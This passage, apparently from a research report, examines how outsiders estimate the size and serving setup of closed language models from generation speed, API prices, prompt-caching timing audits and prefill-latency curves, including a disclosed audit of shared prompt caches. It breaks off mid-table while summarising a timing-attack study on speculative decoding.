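Speculative decoding has one of the largest effects on generation speed. Suppose a small model drafts five tokens at a time, the large model accepts each with 80% probability, and a draft token takes a tenth as long as a step of the large model. By Erdil's formula, each round yields (1 − 0.8⁵) / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 3.4 tokens and takes as long as 1.5 steps, so text arrives about 2.2 times as fast. In Erdil's full model, also with 80% acceptance, speculative decoding doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at a similar cost per token. For Llama 3 70B, the paper reports a gain of 66% in its text but a smaller one, from 69 to 95 tokens per second, in its table of efficient setups. A customer can look for speculative decoding by checking whether predictable text arrives faster.

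Quantization changes speed less than the basic bound suggests. Halving the bytes per weight would double the speed if reading the weights from memory were the only limit. In Erdil's full model, Llama 3 70B runs at 83 tokens per second with 16-bit weights, 99 with 8-bit and 122 with 4-bit, so each halving adds about 20%. The effect can be larger when quantization lets a model fit on one chip or server.

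Newer chips let a provider choose between faster generation and lower cost. Erdil calculated that Llama 3 70B could run at up to 105 tokens per second on Nvidia's V100, 132 on its successor, the A100, and 152 on the next generation, the H100. The number of users each chip can serve may grow much more. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on H100* gives 8,973 tokens per second per chip when each user receives 50 tokens per second. For the newer B200, SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b* gives 44,489 at the same speed per user. A provider that switched from H100s to B200s could therefore serve about five times as many users per chip at the same speed.

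Providers can sell a faster tier of a model at a higher price by using smaller batches and more chips. Each user's tokens arrive sooner, but each chip produces fewer tokens in total. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erdil calculated a maximum of 122 tokens per second on 48 H100s, twice the speed of the efficient setup on 8 chips. Speeds for different models are comparable only if they come from the same kind of tier.

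Load varies by the hour. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied requests to Chinese and other hosts of open models in the last quarter of 2025. Request volume was lowest between 6 and 8 a.m. Beijing time and peaked between 3 and 4 p.m. Several models kept or improved their speed between the first and last weeks observed, so an old measurement may no longer apply.

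Repeating requests averages out some of this variation. When Epoch AI measured the time to first token of GPT and Claude models in 2026, it tested different prompt lengths in random order and repeated each length between 5 and 14 times. It also began every prompt with the same cached text, which it suspects kept its requests on the same servers. This cut the typical deviation for Claude Sonnet 5 at 100,000 tokens from 0.32 to 0.14 seconds, but measurements of Claude Opus 5 stayed much noisier. Similar precautions make sense for generation speed, but repetition cannot remove a lasting difference in hardware or batch size.

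Such differences can be large among companies hosting the same open model. In Artificial Analysis's comparison of 14 hosts, the fastest ran gpt-oss-120b 3,251% faster than the slowest, which puts the slowest at about 53 tokens per second. Another version of the comparison covers 18 hosts and has similar top speeds, but its gap is only 249%. That would put the slowest host at 473 tokens per second, slightly faster than the third-fastest host in the first version, so the 249% figure probably leaves out some hosts.

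Specialized chips account for the extreme speeds, but speed also varies among ordinary hosts. Li and colleagues found that sending each request for DeepSeek-V3.2 to a well-chosen host gave about 90% more tokens per second, on average, than DeepSeek's own API. Several of the researchers work for the company whose routing service supplied the data, so they have an interest in this result. The researchers also caution that hosts may quantize or otherwise alter a model while serving it under the same name.

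The table converts these differences into errors in estimated size, assuming that each factor affects only one of the two models being compared.

| Difference between the two models | Ratio of speeds | Size error, linear rule | Size error, square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit weights, Llama 3 70B | 1.2 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| H100 instead of V100, Llama 3 70B | 1.4 | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |
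| Routed access instead of DeepSeek's own API | 1.9 | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |
| Speculative decoding, Llama 3.1 405B | 2.0 | 2 times | 4 times |
| Fastest setup instead of an efficient one, Llama 3.1 405B | 2.0 | 2 times | 4 times |
| Fastest host instead of the slowest, gpt-oss-120b | 33.5 | 33.5 times | 1,100 times |

### How tightly speed constrains size

Even with a good reference model on the same platform, the range of reasonable estimates is wide. With Llama 3.3 70B as the reference for Opus 4.6, the two rules give 117 and 194 billion active parameters. If speculative decoding doubles the speed of Llama alone, the estimates fall to 58 and 49 billion. If it doubles the speed of Opus alone, they rise to 233 and 778 billion. The full range, about 50 to 780 billion, is a factor of four in either direction around 194 billion. That is a fair margin for active parameters when the reference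 model has a similar speed and runs on similar chips. Without some reason to believe that the chips are similar, the range should be wider.

Total parameters are much less certain. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion per token. Among four open mixtures of experts mentioned in the discussion of Opus 4.5, the ratio of total to active parameters ran from 10 for Qwen3-30B-A3B to 31 for Kimi K2. With 80 billion active parameters, those ratios give totals between 800 billion and 2.5 trillion. Under the Vertex calculation's assumption that leading models use 3% to 5% of their parameters per token, 100 billion active parameters imply a total of 2 to 3.3 trillion. Anthropic could have chosen a ratio outside both ranges.

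Speed is more useful for rejecting extreme claims. When people discussed whether Opus might be ten times as large as the leading Chinese open models, one participant objected that cloud providers would then run it ten times more slowly, but it was only about twice as slow. That slowdown implies about twice the active parameters under the linear rule and about four times under the square-root rule. If the chips are similar, both estimates are evidence against ten times the active parameters. But as another participant replied, Opus could still have ten times as many total parameters.

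## Estimating size from prices

A provider can make a large model fast by spreading it over more chips, but it then has to pay for those chips. Price might therefore indicate a model's size when speed does not. Developers publish their prices, so they are easy to collect. However, a price combines the developer's costs, the demand for the model and a business decision, and customers see only the final price.

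### From a price to a parameter count

The price of a token follows from three quantities:

price = (hardware cost per hour / tokens served per hour) × markup

Outsiders know the price but not the hardware cost, the markup or the number of tokens served per hour. The hardware cost depends on the developer's chips and contracts. The markup is the price divided by the cost of serving. The number of tokens served per hour depends on the number of active parameters, which outsiders want to estimate, but also on the chips, the software, the precision of the weights and the utilization, meaning the share of the server's maximum output that customers use.

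Assume that a fully loaded server's output is inversely proportional to the model's active parameters N, so that it generates K/N tokens per hour. K measures the server's efficiency, and the outsider can estimate it from an open model. With P for the price, H for the hourly hardware cost, U for utilization and m for markup,

N = P × K × U / (H × m)

Suppose a closed model costs $10 per million output tokens. An outsider assumes that a server costs $20 an hour and can generate 20 million tokens per hour when running an open model with 100 billion active parameters. At a guessed utilization of 30%, the server generates 6 million tokens per hour, so a million tokens cost $3.33. A guessed markup of 3 brings the price to $10, which matches the closed model's price, so the closed model should also have about 100 billion active parameters. The table shows how this estimate changes when the guesses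 for utilization and markup change by a factor of three.

| Utilization | Markup 1 | Markup 3 | Markup 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 billion | 33 billion | 11 billion |
| 30% | 300 billion | 100 billion | 33 billion |
| 90% | 900 billion | 300 billion | 100 billion |

A $10 price is consistent with models of 11 to 900 billion active parameters. Even if each guess behind the estimate is off by no more than a factor of two, the range is 25 to 400 billion.

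The hourly hardware cost adds more uncertainty. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic blamed its third-quarter 2026 operating loss partly on $5 billion of short-term computing capacity, which "costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic also runs chips from four suppliers and treats them as one shared pool, so there is no single hourly rate to put into the formula.

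The same filing shows how much a developer's markup can change in a year. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic had $1.16 billion in revenue in the first half of 2025 and spent $1.02 billion on serving customers. A year later, it had $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion, so revenue rose from about 1.1 to 6.8 times the serving cost. Someone who kept using a correct markup estimate from early 2025 would have overestimated model sizes sixfold a year later. These figures are averages over all of Anthropic's products, including subscriptions, and the markup on any one model could be quite different.

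A high markup may not mean a high profit, because the markup also has to pay for developing the models. OnlyCFO (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, calculated that counting half of research and development as a serving cost would cut Anthropic's gross margin for the first half of 2026 from about 85% to 55.5%. OnlyCFO acknowledges that the one-half is arbitrary. Development costs depend on how a company trains its models and how soon it replaces them, so they can raise prices even if the served model stays the same size.

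### How much idle hardware costs

Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured how utilization affects cost by renting a machine with two H100 chips and running three open models on it, each at 16-bit and 8-bit precision. Requests arrived at seven rates, from 1 to 200 per second, and each had 512 input tokens and 256 output tokens. Patil divided the rental price by the output to get the cost per million output tokens.

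| Model | Active and total parameters | One request per second, 16-bit | Full load, 16-bit | Full load, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 and 8 billion | $7.60 | $0.31 | $0.24 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 and 30 billion | $7.60 | $0.36 | $0.21 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, on both chips | 12.9 and 46.7 billion | $15.25 | $0.87 | $0.52 |

At one request per second, the server generates about 255 tokens per second whichever model it runs, because the request rate limits its output. Llama and Qwen therefore cost the same, and Mixtral costs twice as much only because it occupies two chips. The cost of a nearly idle server doesn't indicate the model's size.

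Patil found that costs were 2.5 to 24 times as high at low to moderate load as at full load, and up to 36 times as high near idle. The 24-fold figure for Llama and the 36-fold figure for Qwen at 8 bits were both measured at one request per second. Llama still cost 2.5 times its minimum at 10 requests per second, but only 18% more than its minimum at 25.

A developer with millions of customers can keep its servers far busier than one request per second. But demand varies through the day, and a provider that promises quick replies cannot run at full load. At 50 requests per second, where Llama was nearly as cheap to serve as it got, the slowest 1% of requests waited about a second for their first token. Utilization could easily differ by a factor of two between two popular models.

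Patil also concluded that active parameters, more than total parameters, seem to determine the cost at full load. At 8 bits, Qwen cost 12% less to run than Llama despite having almost four times as many total parameters. At 16 bits, the order reverses, and the three models' costs rise with their total parameters. Patil calls the finding suggestive and wants tests on larger models. There is good theoretical reason to expect it, since arithmetic per token depends on active parameters, but these measurements barely support it. Cost also followed size only loosely. Llama has 2.7 times as many active parameters as Qwen but cost only 14% more to run at 8 bits, so a small error in the estimated cost could mean a large error in the estimated size.

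### Why output tokens cost more than input tokens

Claude Opus costs five times as much per output token as per input token, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna cost six times as much, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026). A thousand prompt tokens can share one read of the weights during prefill, but during decode a token can share a read only with other users' tokens.

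Erdil's speed formula shows what the ratio might reveal. Arithmetic usually limits prefill and takes 2N/C per token. Reading the weights usually limits decode and takes pN/(bB) per token when b users share each reading. Dividing the decode time by the prefill time gives

decode cost / prefill cost = pC / (2bB)

N cancels, so the ratio depends on the chip (C and B), the precision (p) and the batch size (b) but not on the number of parameters. With Finn's numbers for Llama 70B, the two costs are equal at about 295 users, so the ratio is 295/b. A ratio of 5 would mean batches of about 59 users, and a ratio of 6 about 49. This estimate leaves out the KV cache and assumes the developer applies the same markup to input and output.

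Developers don't seem to set the ratio of output price to input price this carefully. OpenAI charged four times as much for o3's output as for its input, and kept that ratio when it cut both prices by 80%. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro both had a ratio of 8, although Pro cost 12 times as much, and GPT-5.4 had a ratio of 6. Claude Opus and the cheaper Claude Sonnet share a ratio of 5. Using the same round number for several models looks more like a pricing rule than a measurement of batch sizes. Surcharges for long prompts and discounts for cached ones also complicate the comparison.

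### A regression of price on size

In *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, a paper for a June 2026 conference in Rome, Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti tried to estimate model size directly from published prices. They took prices and parameter counts as of 20 April 2026 from LLM Stats, a website that lists about 276 models, and removed one outlier. They relied mainly on input prices because reasoning tokens might distort output prices, though the two prices are closely correlated (0.86).

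The correlation between parameter count and input price was only 0.45 overall, but it rose from 0.38 for 2024 to 0.55 for 2025 and 0.80 for 2026. A power law, in which price is proportional to size raised to some exponent, explained 46% of the variation overall, 53% for 2024, 45% for 2025 and 58% for 2026. The exponent was below one each year, so prices rose more slowly than size. Solving each year's fitted curve for size gave estimates for closed models from their prices.

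| Model | Input price per million tokens | Estimated parameters | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025 curve) | $0.50 | 1.6 trillion | 0.2 to 12 trillion |
| GPT-5.2 (2025 curve) | $1.75 | 74 trillion | 10 to 530 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 (2026 curve) | $2.50 | 11 trillion | 3.5 to 38 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026 curve) | $3.00 | 17 trillion | 5 to 54 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026 curve) | $5.00 | 46 trillion | 14 to 150 trillion |
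| GPT-5.2 Pro (2025 curve) | $21.00 | 145,000 trillion | 20,000 to 1,000,000 trillion |

The researchers say the GPT-5.2 Pro estimate is probably wrong, since no other model was nearly as expensive, and suggest that its price includes a premium. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model of the estimated size would fill the memory of about 1.8 million H100 chips.

The other estimates don't look much better. GPT-5.2 comes out more than six times as large as the more expensive GPT-5.4 because their release dates, December 2025 and March 2026, put them on different curves. On the 2026 curve, GPT-5.2 would have about 5.6 trillion parameters instead of 74 trillion. For Opus 4.6, even the lower limit of 14 trillion is several times the 2 to 3.3 trillion that speed comparisons on Google's cloud suggested, although those figures are unconfirmed too.

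Inverting the curve makes the size estimates very sensitive to price. Size grows with the square of the price on the 2026 curve and with roughly its cube on the 2025 curve. Part of this sensitivity arises because inverting a fit of price on size gives a steeper curve than fitting size on price directly, and the gap widens as the data get noisier. The exponents of the two direct fits multiply to R², the share of variation explained. For 2026, the exponent of price on size is about 0.5 and R² is 0.58, so a direct fit of size on price would have an exponent of about 1.16. Doubling the price would then multiply the estimated size by 2.2 instead of 4.

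The paper also doesn't separate total from active parameters, though serving costs depend mostly on the active ones. It gives no probability for its ranges, so they aren't prediction intervals in the usual sense.

### Why open-model prices do not transfer

The regression assumes that price and size are related in the same way for closed models as for models with published sizes. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis with no named author, compared 206 closed and 152 open-weight models on OpenRouter in November 2026, using an average of input and output prices that weighted input three times as heavily. The median closed model cost $1.975 per million tokens and the median open model $0.352, a ratio of 5.6 with a 95% confidence interval of 3.75 to 9.05. The gap hasn't measurably changed since 2023. *AI inference pricing is more volatile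 than most people realize*, a forum post by the makers of a price index, reports that open models are 81% cheaper on equivalent platforms, a ratio of about 5.3.

Several companies can host the same open model and compete on price, whereas the developer of a closed model controls who sells it and has to recover its training costs. Closed models may also be larger or better on average. The Stochastic Parrot didn't adjust for size or quality, so the 5.6 is not a pure markup.

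If the whole price gap were markup, prices would be 5.6 times too high, which on the 2026 curve inflates the size estimate by a factor of 31. Correcting for this would lower the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 46 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion, with a range of about 0.6 to 3.3 trillion from the gap's confidence interval alone. These numbers look more believable, but that isn't evidence for them, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of the gap is markup in its case.

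### Prices that moved while the model stayed the same

On 10 June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of its o3 reasoning model from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. OpenAI said in its developer forum announcement, *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro* (edwinarbus, 2025), that it had optimized the software that runs the model and that o3 was still the "same exact model". Willison quoted Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, as saying that the company had not quantized o3 and that the weights were the same. Microsoft also adopted the new price on its cloud (Microsoft, 2025).

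When o3's price fell to a fifth overnight, an outsider who assumed that size is proportional to price would have concluded that the model had also shrunk to a fifth of its size. The 2026 regression curve would have implied a 25-fold reduction in size, and the 2025 curve about 135-fold.

OpenAI's explanation may be incomplete. Neowin's *OpenAI slashes o3 price by 80%* (2025) reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro offered nearly the same performance at a quarter of the cost, so OpenAI also had a reason to accept a lower markup. Willison (2025) noted that the cut brought o3 to the same price as OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Whether the cut came from cheaper serving, a lower markup or both, the number of parameters did not change.

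OpenAI released o3-pro at the same time for ten times the new price of o3, and said that it used "even more compute". If OpenAI does not bill some of that extra computation as tokens, it has to recover the cost through a higher price per token. Expensive "pro" versions may therefore do more work per answer without being larger models, which could explain why the regression failed so badly on GPT-5.2 Pro.

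Serving costs can also change while prices stay the same. The Information's *Anthropic's Invasion of Slack, OpenAI Cuts Inference Costs in Half* reported in June 2026 that internal optimizations had cut OpenAI's cost of running models by more than half. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* credits better routing and production software for getting more work out of the same hardware. Developers of closed models tend not to change the prices of older models, according to *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, so their price lists may reflect serving costs at launch. A new model can also launch at an older model's price. Claude Opus 4.7 launched at the same $5 and $25 as Opus 4.6, so the regression estimates 46 trillion parameters for both, although the new tokenizer suggests that Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 from scratch.

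Any calibration based on prices goes out of date. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimated that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year. But The Stochastic Parrot found no clear trend when it compared models' current prices with the dates OpenRouter listed them. These results can all be true if developers keep selling better models at similar prices. None of them shows how prices change for models of a fixed size, which a size estimate would need.

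### What a price can support

A price can give an upper limit on active parameters if the developer isn't selling below cost. In the $10 model example, setting the markup to 1 and utilization to 100% gives 1 trillion active parameters. A larger model would lose money on that server even at full utilization. The price doesn't give a lower limit, because a developer can charge as much for a small model as customers will pay.

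The limit depends on a generous guess about the server's efficiency. If the developer's software is twice as efficient as the open-model hosts' software, the limit doubles. The limit also fails if the developer subsidizes the model. Anthropic's revenue in early 2025 was only 1.1 times its serving costs on average, so it may well have sold some products at a loss. The lowest price a developer has sustained for an unchanged model gives the tightest limit. The 2025 price cut lowered the limit for o3 to a fifth of what its launch price implied.

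Prices can also help rank models by size when one developer released them at about the same time and sells them in the same way. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 came out in the same month at $5 and $3 per million input tokens, which suggests that Opus is larger. The similar speeds of Opus and Sonnet on Amazon's cloud don't rule this out. A higher markup on the stronger model would explain the prices equally well, so the ranking is plausible but not certain, and the ratio of the prices doesn't give the ratio of the sizes.

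Prices can't be used to compare the sizes of models from different developers, because markups and hardware differ too much. Nor can they be used when the comparison involves introductory discounts, "pro" versions or models released far apart. Even within one company, a price ranking can disappear overnight, as when OpenAI's o3 went from costing five times as much as GPT-4.1 on 9 June 2025 to costing the same the next day.

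## What prompt caching and response timing show about serving

Providers usually charge much less for cached input. GPT-5.6 Sol costs $4 per million new input tokens but $0.40 per million for text that OpenAI's servers have recently processed. Cached text also gets a faster reply, and customers can measure the difference. Outsiders can learn little about a model's size from these timings, but they have used them to work out which customers share a cache and, in one case, what type of model was behind an API.

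### Why only the beginning can be reused

Prompt caching reuses the key and value vectors that the model computes for each token at every attention layer during prefill. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 101* reports that this reduces latency by up to 80% for prompts longer than 10,000 tokens.

In a chat model, each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. The vectors for "fox" in "The quick brown fox jumps" therefore depend only on the first four words, so the server can reuse them for "The quick brown fox runs". It can reuse nothing for "A quick brown fox jumps", because the first word is different and all the later words attend to it. Changing the third token of a 10,000-token prompt makes the stored vectors of 9,998 tokens useless.

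According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and OpenAI's equivalent guide, a prompt must match a cached one exactly from the first token. Servers can find a match without comparing whole texts. Anthropic computes a hash, a short code derived from the text, of everything up to a chosen point. Any change before that point produces a different hash, so the server finds no match.

### An audit of 17 providers

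In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether providers cached prompts and which customers shared the cache. They compared response times for prompts that could not be in the cache with response times for prompts that might be.

Each prompt consisted of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, which common tokenizers turn into 5,000 tokens. Two such prompts have a chance of less than 10⁻²⁵ of sharing even their first 15 tokens, so a fresh prompt was almost certain to miss the cache. To attempt a hit, the researchers sent a random prompt up to 25 times from a "victim" account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% but a different ending from an "attacker" account. They limited each answer to one token, so the total response time was the time to first token. They collected 250 response times for attempted hits and 250 for misses, in random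 order.

If the provider doesn't cache, both procedures produce misses and the two sets of times come from the same distribution. The researchers checked this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible waiting time, it compares the share of attempted hits that were faster with the share of misses that were faster. The largest difference in favor of the hits is the test statistic D. With 250 times in each set, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance is approximately

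p ≈ exp(−250 D²)

The test detects caching only if p is below 10⁻⁸, or lower still when several tests are run, so D must be at least about 0.27. For example, if 60% of the attempted hits but only 30% of the misses arrived within half a second, D would be 0.30 and the test would detect caching. A provider that doesn't cache would be wrongly flagged as caching about once in 100 million tests. A test with 25 victim requests used about 34 million prompt tokens and cost $1.69 to $8.44 on the chat models.

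In September and early October 2024, the researchers tested for caching by first sending identical prompts from a single account. If they detected caching, they repeated the test with prompts that had different endings, then with two users in the same organization, and finally with users in different organizations.

| Who shared the cache | Providers |
|---|---|
| All customers | Azure and OpenAI (both for an embedding model), Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity, Replicate |
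| Members of one organization | Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku), OpenAI (GPT-4o mini) |
| No caching detected | Amazon, Azure (GPT-4o mini), Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI, Together |

Eight of the 17 providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache among all their customers. The results for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini matched what Anthropic and OpenAI had published about their caches, which is good evidence that the audit works. Caching also depends on the host, since the researchers detected it for Claude 3 Haiku on Anthropic's own API but not on Amazon's.

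Timing tests can miss caching that exists. DeepSeek's API reported how many tokens came from its cache, which confirmed that the tests were producing cache hits, but response times for hits and misses didn't differ significantly.

For most providers, a single victim request was enough to reveal the cache. OpenAI's and Azure's embedding models needed 25. The researchers thought this might be because requests went at random to several servers with separate caches. With 50 such servers, one request would leave a copy on 2% of them, five requests on about 10%, and 25 on about 40%. Of these, only 25 requests could produce a difference of 0.27. OpenAI now states in its documentation that individual machines hold cached states and that busy traffic can overflow to other machines.

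A shared cache creates a privacy risk, because a fast reply can suggest that another customer recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. The researchers found no practical way to reconstruct unknown prompts from this timing. They told the providers about their results in October 2024 and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out.

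The timings were not useful for inferring model size. Fireworks hosted Llama models of many sizes, and the researchers found no clear relationship between a model's size and how easily they could distinguish cache hits from misses.

### How the audit exposed a decoder-only model

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, for uses such as search. Almost all chat models are decoder-only transformers, in which tokens attend only to earlier tokens, but many embedding models are encoders, in which every token attends to every other token. OpenAI had published nothing about the architecture of text-embedding-3-small.

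In an encoder, changing the last word changes the vectors of all the words before it, so a server can't reuse its work on the first 95% of a prompt when the ending is different. The audit found faster replies from text-embedding-3-small in this situation. Gu and colleagues also confirmed that the embedding changed with the ending, so the server was not returning a stored answer. They concluded that the model is decoder-only, assuming it is a transformer.

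A system that cut long texts into chunks and ran an encoder on each chunk separately could also reuse the early chunks. The audit's 5,000-token prompts don't rule this out, though a decoder-only model is the simpler explanation.

In the same experiment, the fast replies to a repeated prompt contained embeddings that differed from those in most of the slow replies by about 0.00001 to 0.0001 per number. The researchers suggested that OpenAI might store the cached vectors at lower precision. Some of the slowest replies had a third version of the embedding, perhaps because a different type of GPU had calculated it. Small numerical differences like these may also explain why a chat model's answers vary at temperature zero.

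### What the published cache rules reveal

Most large developers now publish their caching rules, which hint at how their servers store data. When OpenAI introduced prompt caching in 2024, its API reused prompts from 1,024 tokens upwards in steps of 128. The fixed step suggests that the servers stored the vectors in blocks of 128 tokens. In GPT-5.5, the points where reuse can end are 2,048 tokens apart. From GPT-5.6 onwards, reuse can end at the end of a message or wherever the customer places a marker. The step size is therefore set by the serving software, which OpenAI has changed at least twice.

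The minimum length of a cacheable prompt is harder to interpret. Anthropic requires at least 4,096 tokens for Opus 4.6, 2,048 for Opus 4.7, 1,024 for Opus 4.8 and 512 for Opus 5, although all four models have the same input price. Later models might store less data per token, or Anthropic might have improved its software for handling short cache entries.

Reiner Pope, who heads the chip company MatX, tried to identify the storage hardware from cache lifetimes in a lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast. An entry takes up part of a device's capacity while it is stored and part of its bandwidth when the server reads it back. Capacity and bandwidth are in balance when reading the whole device takes about as long as entries stay on it. Pope estimated that this read takes about 20 milliseconds for a GPU's main memory, 1 to 10 seconds for ordinary server memory, a minute for flash storage and an hour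 for spinning disks. Anthropic sells cache lifetimes of five minutes and one hour, so he guessed that it uses flash and spinning disks, though he was surprised that anyone would use disks for this.

Anthropic, by contrast, says that cached vectors are "held in memory" until they expire for customers covered by its zero-data-retention terms. OpenAI more explicitly describes two kinds of storage. Its models before GPT-5.6 have an in-memory option that usually lasts 5 to 10 minutes and an extended option that lasts up to 24 hours, and OpenAI says it may keep encrypted vectors in storage local to the GPU.

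Prices for writing to the cache might show how much storage costs. Anthropic charges 25% more than its normal input price to store text for five minutes and 100% more for an hour. OpenAI charges 25% more for 30 minutes and 150% more for 12 hours. If each surcharge is a fixed fee plus a charge for each minute of storage, the per-minute charge is about 1.4% of the input price at Anthropic and 0.18% at OpenAI.

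OpenAI could be using cheaper storage, but the prices are weak evidence of that. Each company applies the same percentages to models with very different prices and presumably different designs. OpenAI also says that the cache lifetime only determines whether a customer gets the discount. The server may have already discarded the vectors, in which case the customer pays the cached price for text that the model has processed again.

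### Waiting time and prompt length

Without caching, prefill time depends on prompt length, and how it grows with length gives a clue to the model's attention design. In full attention, every token attends to all earlier tokens. A prompt of n tokens has about n²/2 such pairs, so doubling its length roughly quadruples the attention work. The rest of the model does a fixed amount of work per token.

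Epoch AI measured the time to first token in 2026 for two GPT and two Claude models with reasoning turned off. The prompts ranged from about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. Each contained a unique 16-digit number near the start, so the server could not reuse anything after it. Epoch AI then fitted the curve

time = α + βx + γx²

where x is the prompt length in millions of tokens and γ measures the curvature. The intervals in the table come from a second fit that repeatedly resampled the data.

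| Model | γ, with 95% interval | Time added by 10,000 tokens at a length of 100,000 | The same at 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.0 (6.8 to 9.1) | 0.071 s | 0.216 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.4 (9.0 to 13.0) | 0.136 s | 0.324 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.2 (−1.2 to 1.3) | 0.129 s | 0.129 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.6 (−6.3 to 9.7) | 0.218 s | 0.218 s |

The GPT models take longer to process each additional token as prompts get longer, while Sonnet 5 takes the same time for each one. Epoch AI calculated the Claude times from straight-line fits. A straight line is well supported for Sonnet, but the Opus measurements were so noisy that the interval for Opus includes both a straight line and the curvature of GPT-5.6 Terra. Epoch AI describes Opus as consistent with a straight line in the main text and, more accurately, as inconclusive in the appendix.

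Random delays on busy servers probably don't explain the difference. Epoch AI repeated the analysis with two models that treat part of the waiting time as queueing delay, and both found curvature similar to the original analysis.

Attention design is a more likely explanation. Many open models use less full attention so they can handle long prompts. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 use it in only one of every four attention layers, which cuts the quadratic work by a factor of four. GLM-5.3-Flash uses sparse attention, in which each token attends to selected earlier tokens. Anthropic has probably done something similar in Sonnet 5. The quadratic term in the fitted curve for GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for 7.5 of the 18 seconds a prompt of 850,000 tokens takes.

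A developer could also straighten the curve by assigning more chips to longer prompts. Suppose prefill for a prompt of n tokens requires bn + cn² operations and the number of chips is proportional to n. The time is then proportional to b + cn, which is a straight line. Dividing the line's intercept by its slope gives b/c, the prompt length at which the quadratic work equals the linear work. Sonnet 5's line has an intercept of 0.49 seconds and a slope of 12.9 seconds per million tokens, so this length would be at most 38,000 tokens. It is about 690,000 tokens for GPT-5.6 Terra and 1.1 million for Sol, based on their fitted curves. Sonnet's attention would therefore have to do far more quadratic work, relative to the linear work, than either GPT model's. That seems unlikely for a model that Anthropic sells with a million-token context. A smaller increase in chips for longer prompts could still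 have flattened Sonnet's curve a little.

OpenAI seems to be changing its approach too. GPT-6.1 Sol has 59% less curvature than GPT-6 Sol. It takes a second longer to start answering at 50,000 tokens but is 2.3 seconds faster at 850,000. GPT-6 Astra still has strong curvature. OpenAI could have changed GPT-6.1 Sol's attention or the way its servers handle long prompts, and the timings are consistent with either.

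### Long-prompt surcharges

When a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price of these models and raises the output price by half. The higher rates apply to the whole request, so 272,000 input tokens on GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.09 and 273,000 cost $2.18. Epoch AI contrasts this with the fixed price of Claude models, which is accurate for the two it tested, but Anthropic charges five times as much for Haiku 5.5 when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens.

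The curvature explains part of OpenAI's surcharge. According to the fitted curves, a token takes 1.7 times as long to process in a 1-million-token prompt as in a 100,000-token prompt on Sol, and 2.1 times as long on Terra, which is close to the doubling in price. However, at 272,000 tokens the time per token is only 14% higher on Sol and 22% higher on Terra, so the price rises much earlier and more abruptly than prefill time per token.

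The threshold probably comes from the original GPT-5, which rejected inputs longer than 272,000 tokens. OpenAI seems to have kept that limit as the cutoff for normal pricing when it began accepting longer prompts.

Other details also look like pricing policy. OpenAI applies the same multipliers to GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna as to the GPT-5.6 models, although Astra's time per token rises more slowly with length than Terra's. GPT-6 Sol's waiting times closely follow those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it costs half as much. The surcharge on output and cached input can't come from prefill, but it may reflect the memory that a long conversation occupies, since the chips read the whole KV cache for every new token.

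Pope used a price threshold to estimate the size of that cache. Gemini's price rises at 200,000 tokens, and he assumed that this was the length at which reading the cache takes as long as the arithmetic. For a model with N active parameters on chips that perform 300 operations for every byte they can read, this gives

bytes per token = N / (300 × 200,000)

A guess of 100 billion active parameters gives about 1,700 bytes, which Pope considered plausible but perhaps a little small. The assumption is fragile. For Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters and 360,000 bytes per token, the same formula gives a threshold of only about 1,100 tokens. Google may have set its threshold for reasons unrelated to this balance, in which case the estimate means little.

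### Speculative decoding in a streamed answer

Once the answer starts, the gaps between tokens can reveal whether the provider uses speculative decoding. Each round of drafting and checking takes about the same time whether the large model accepts all the drafted tokens or rejects the first, so predictable text arrives in bursts and faster than surprising text. Quantization and faster chips speed up every token, so they don't leave this pattern.

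In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) compared how long three versions of GPT-4 took to generate the first 100 tokens of easy answers, such as counting from 1 to 100, and harder ones, such as writing a program to test for prime numbers.

| Version of GPT-4 | Difference in speed |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | None |
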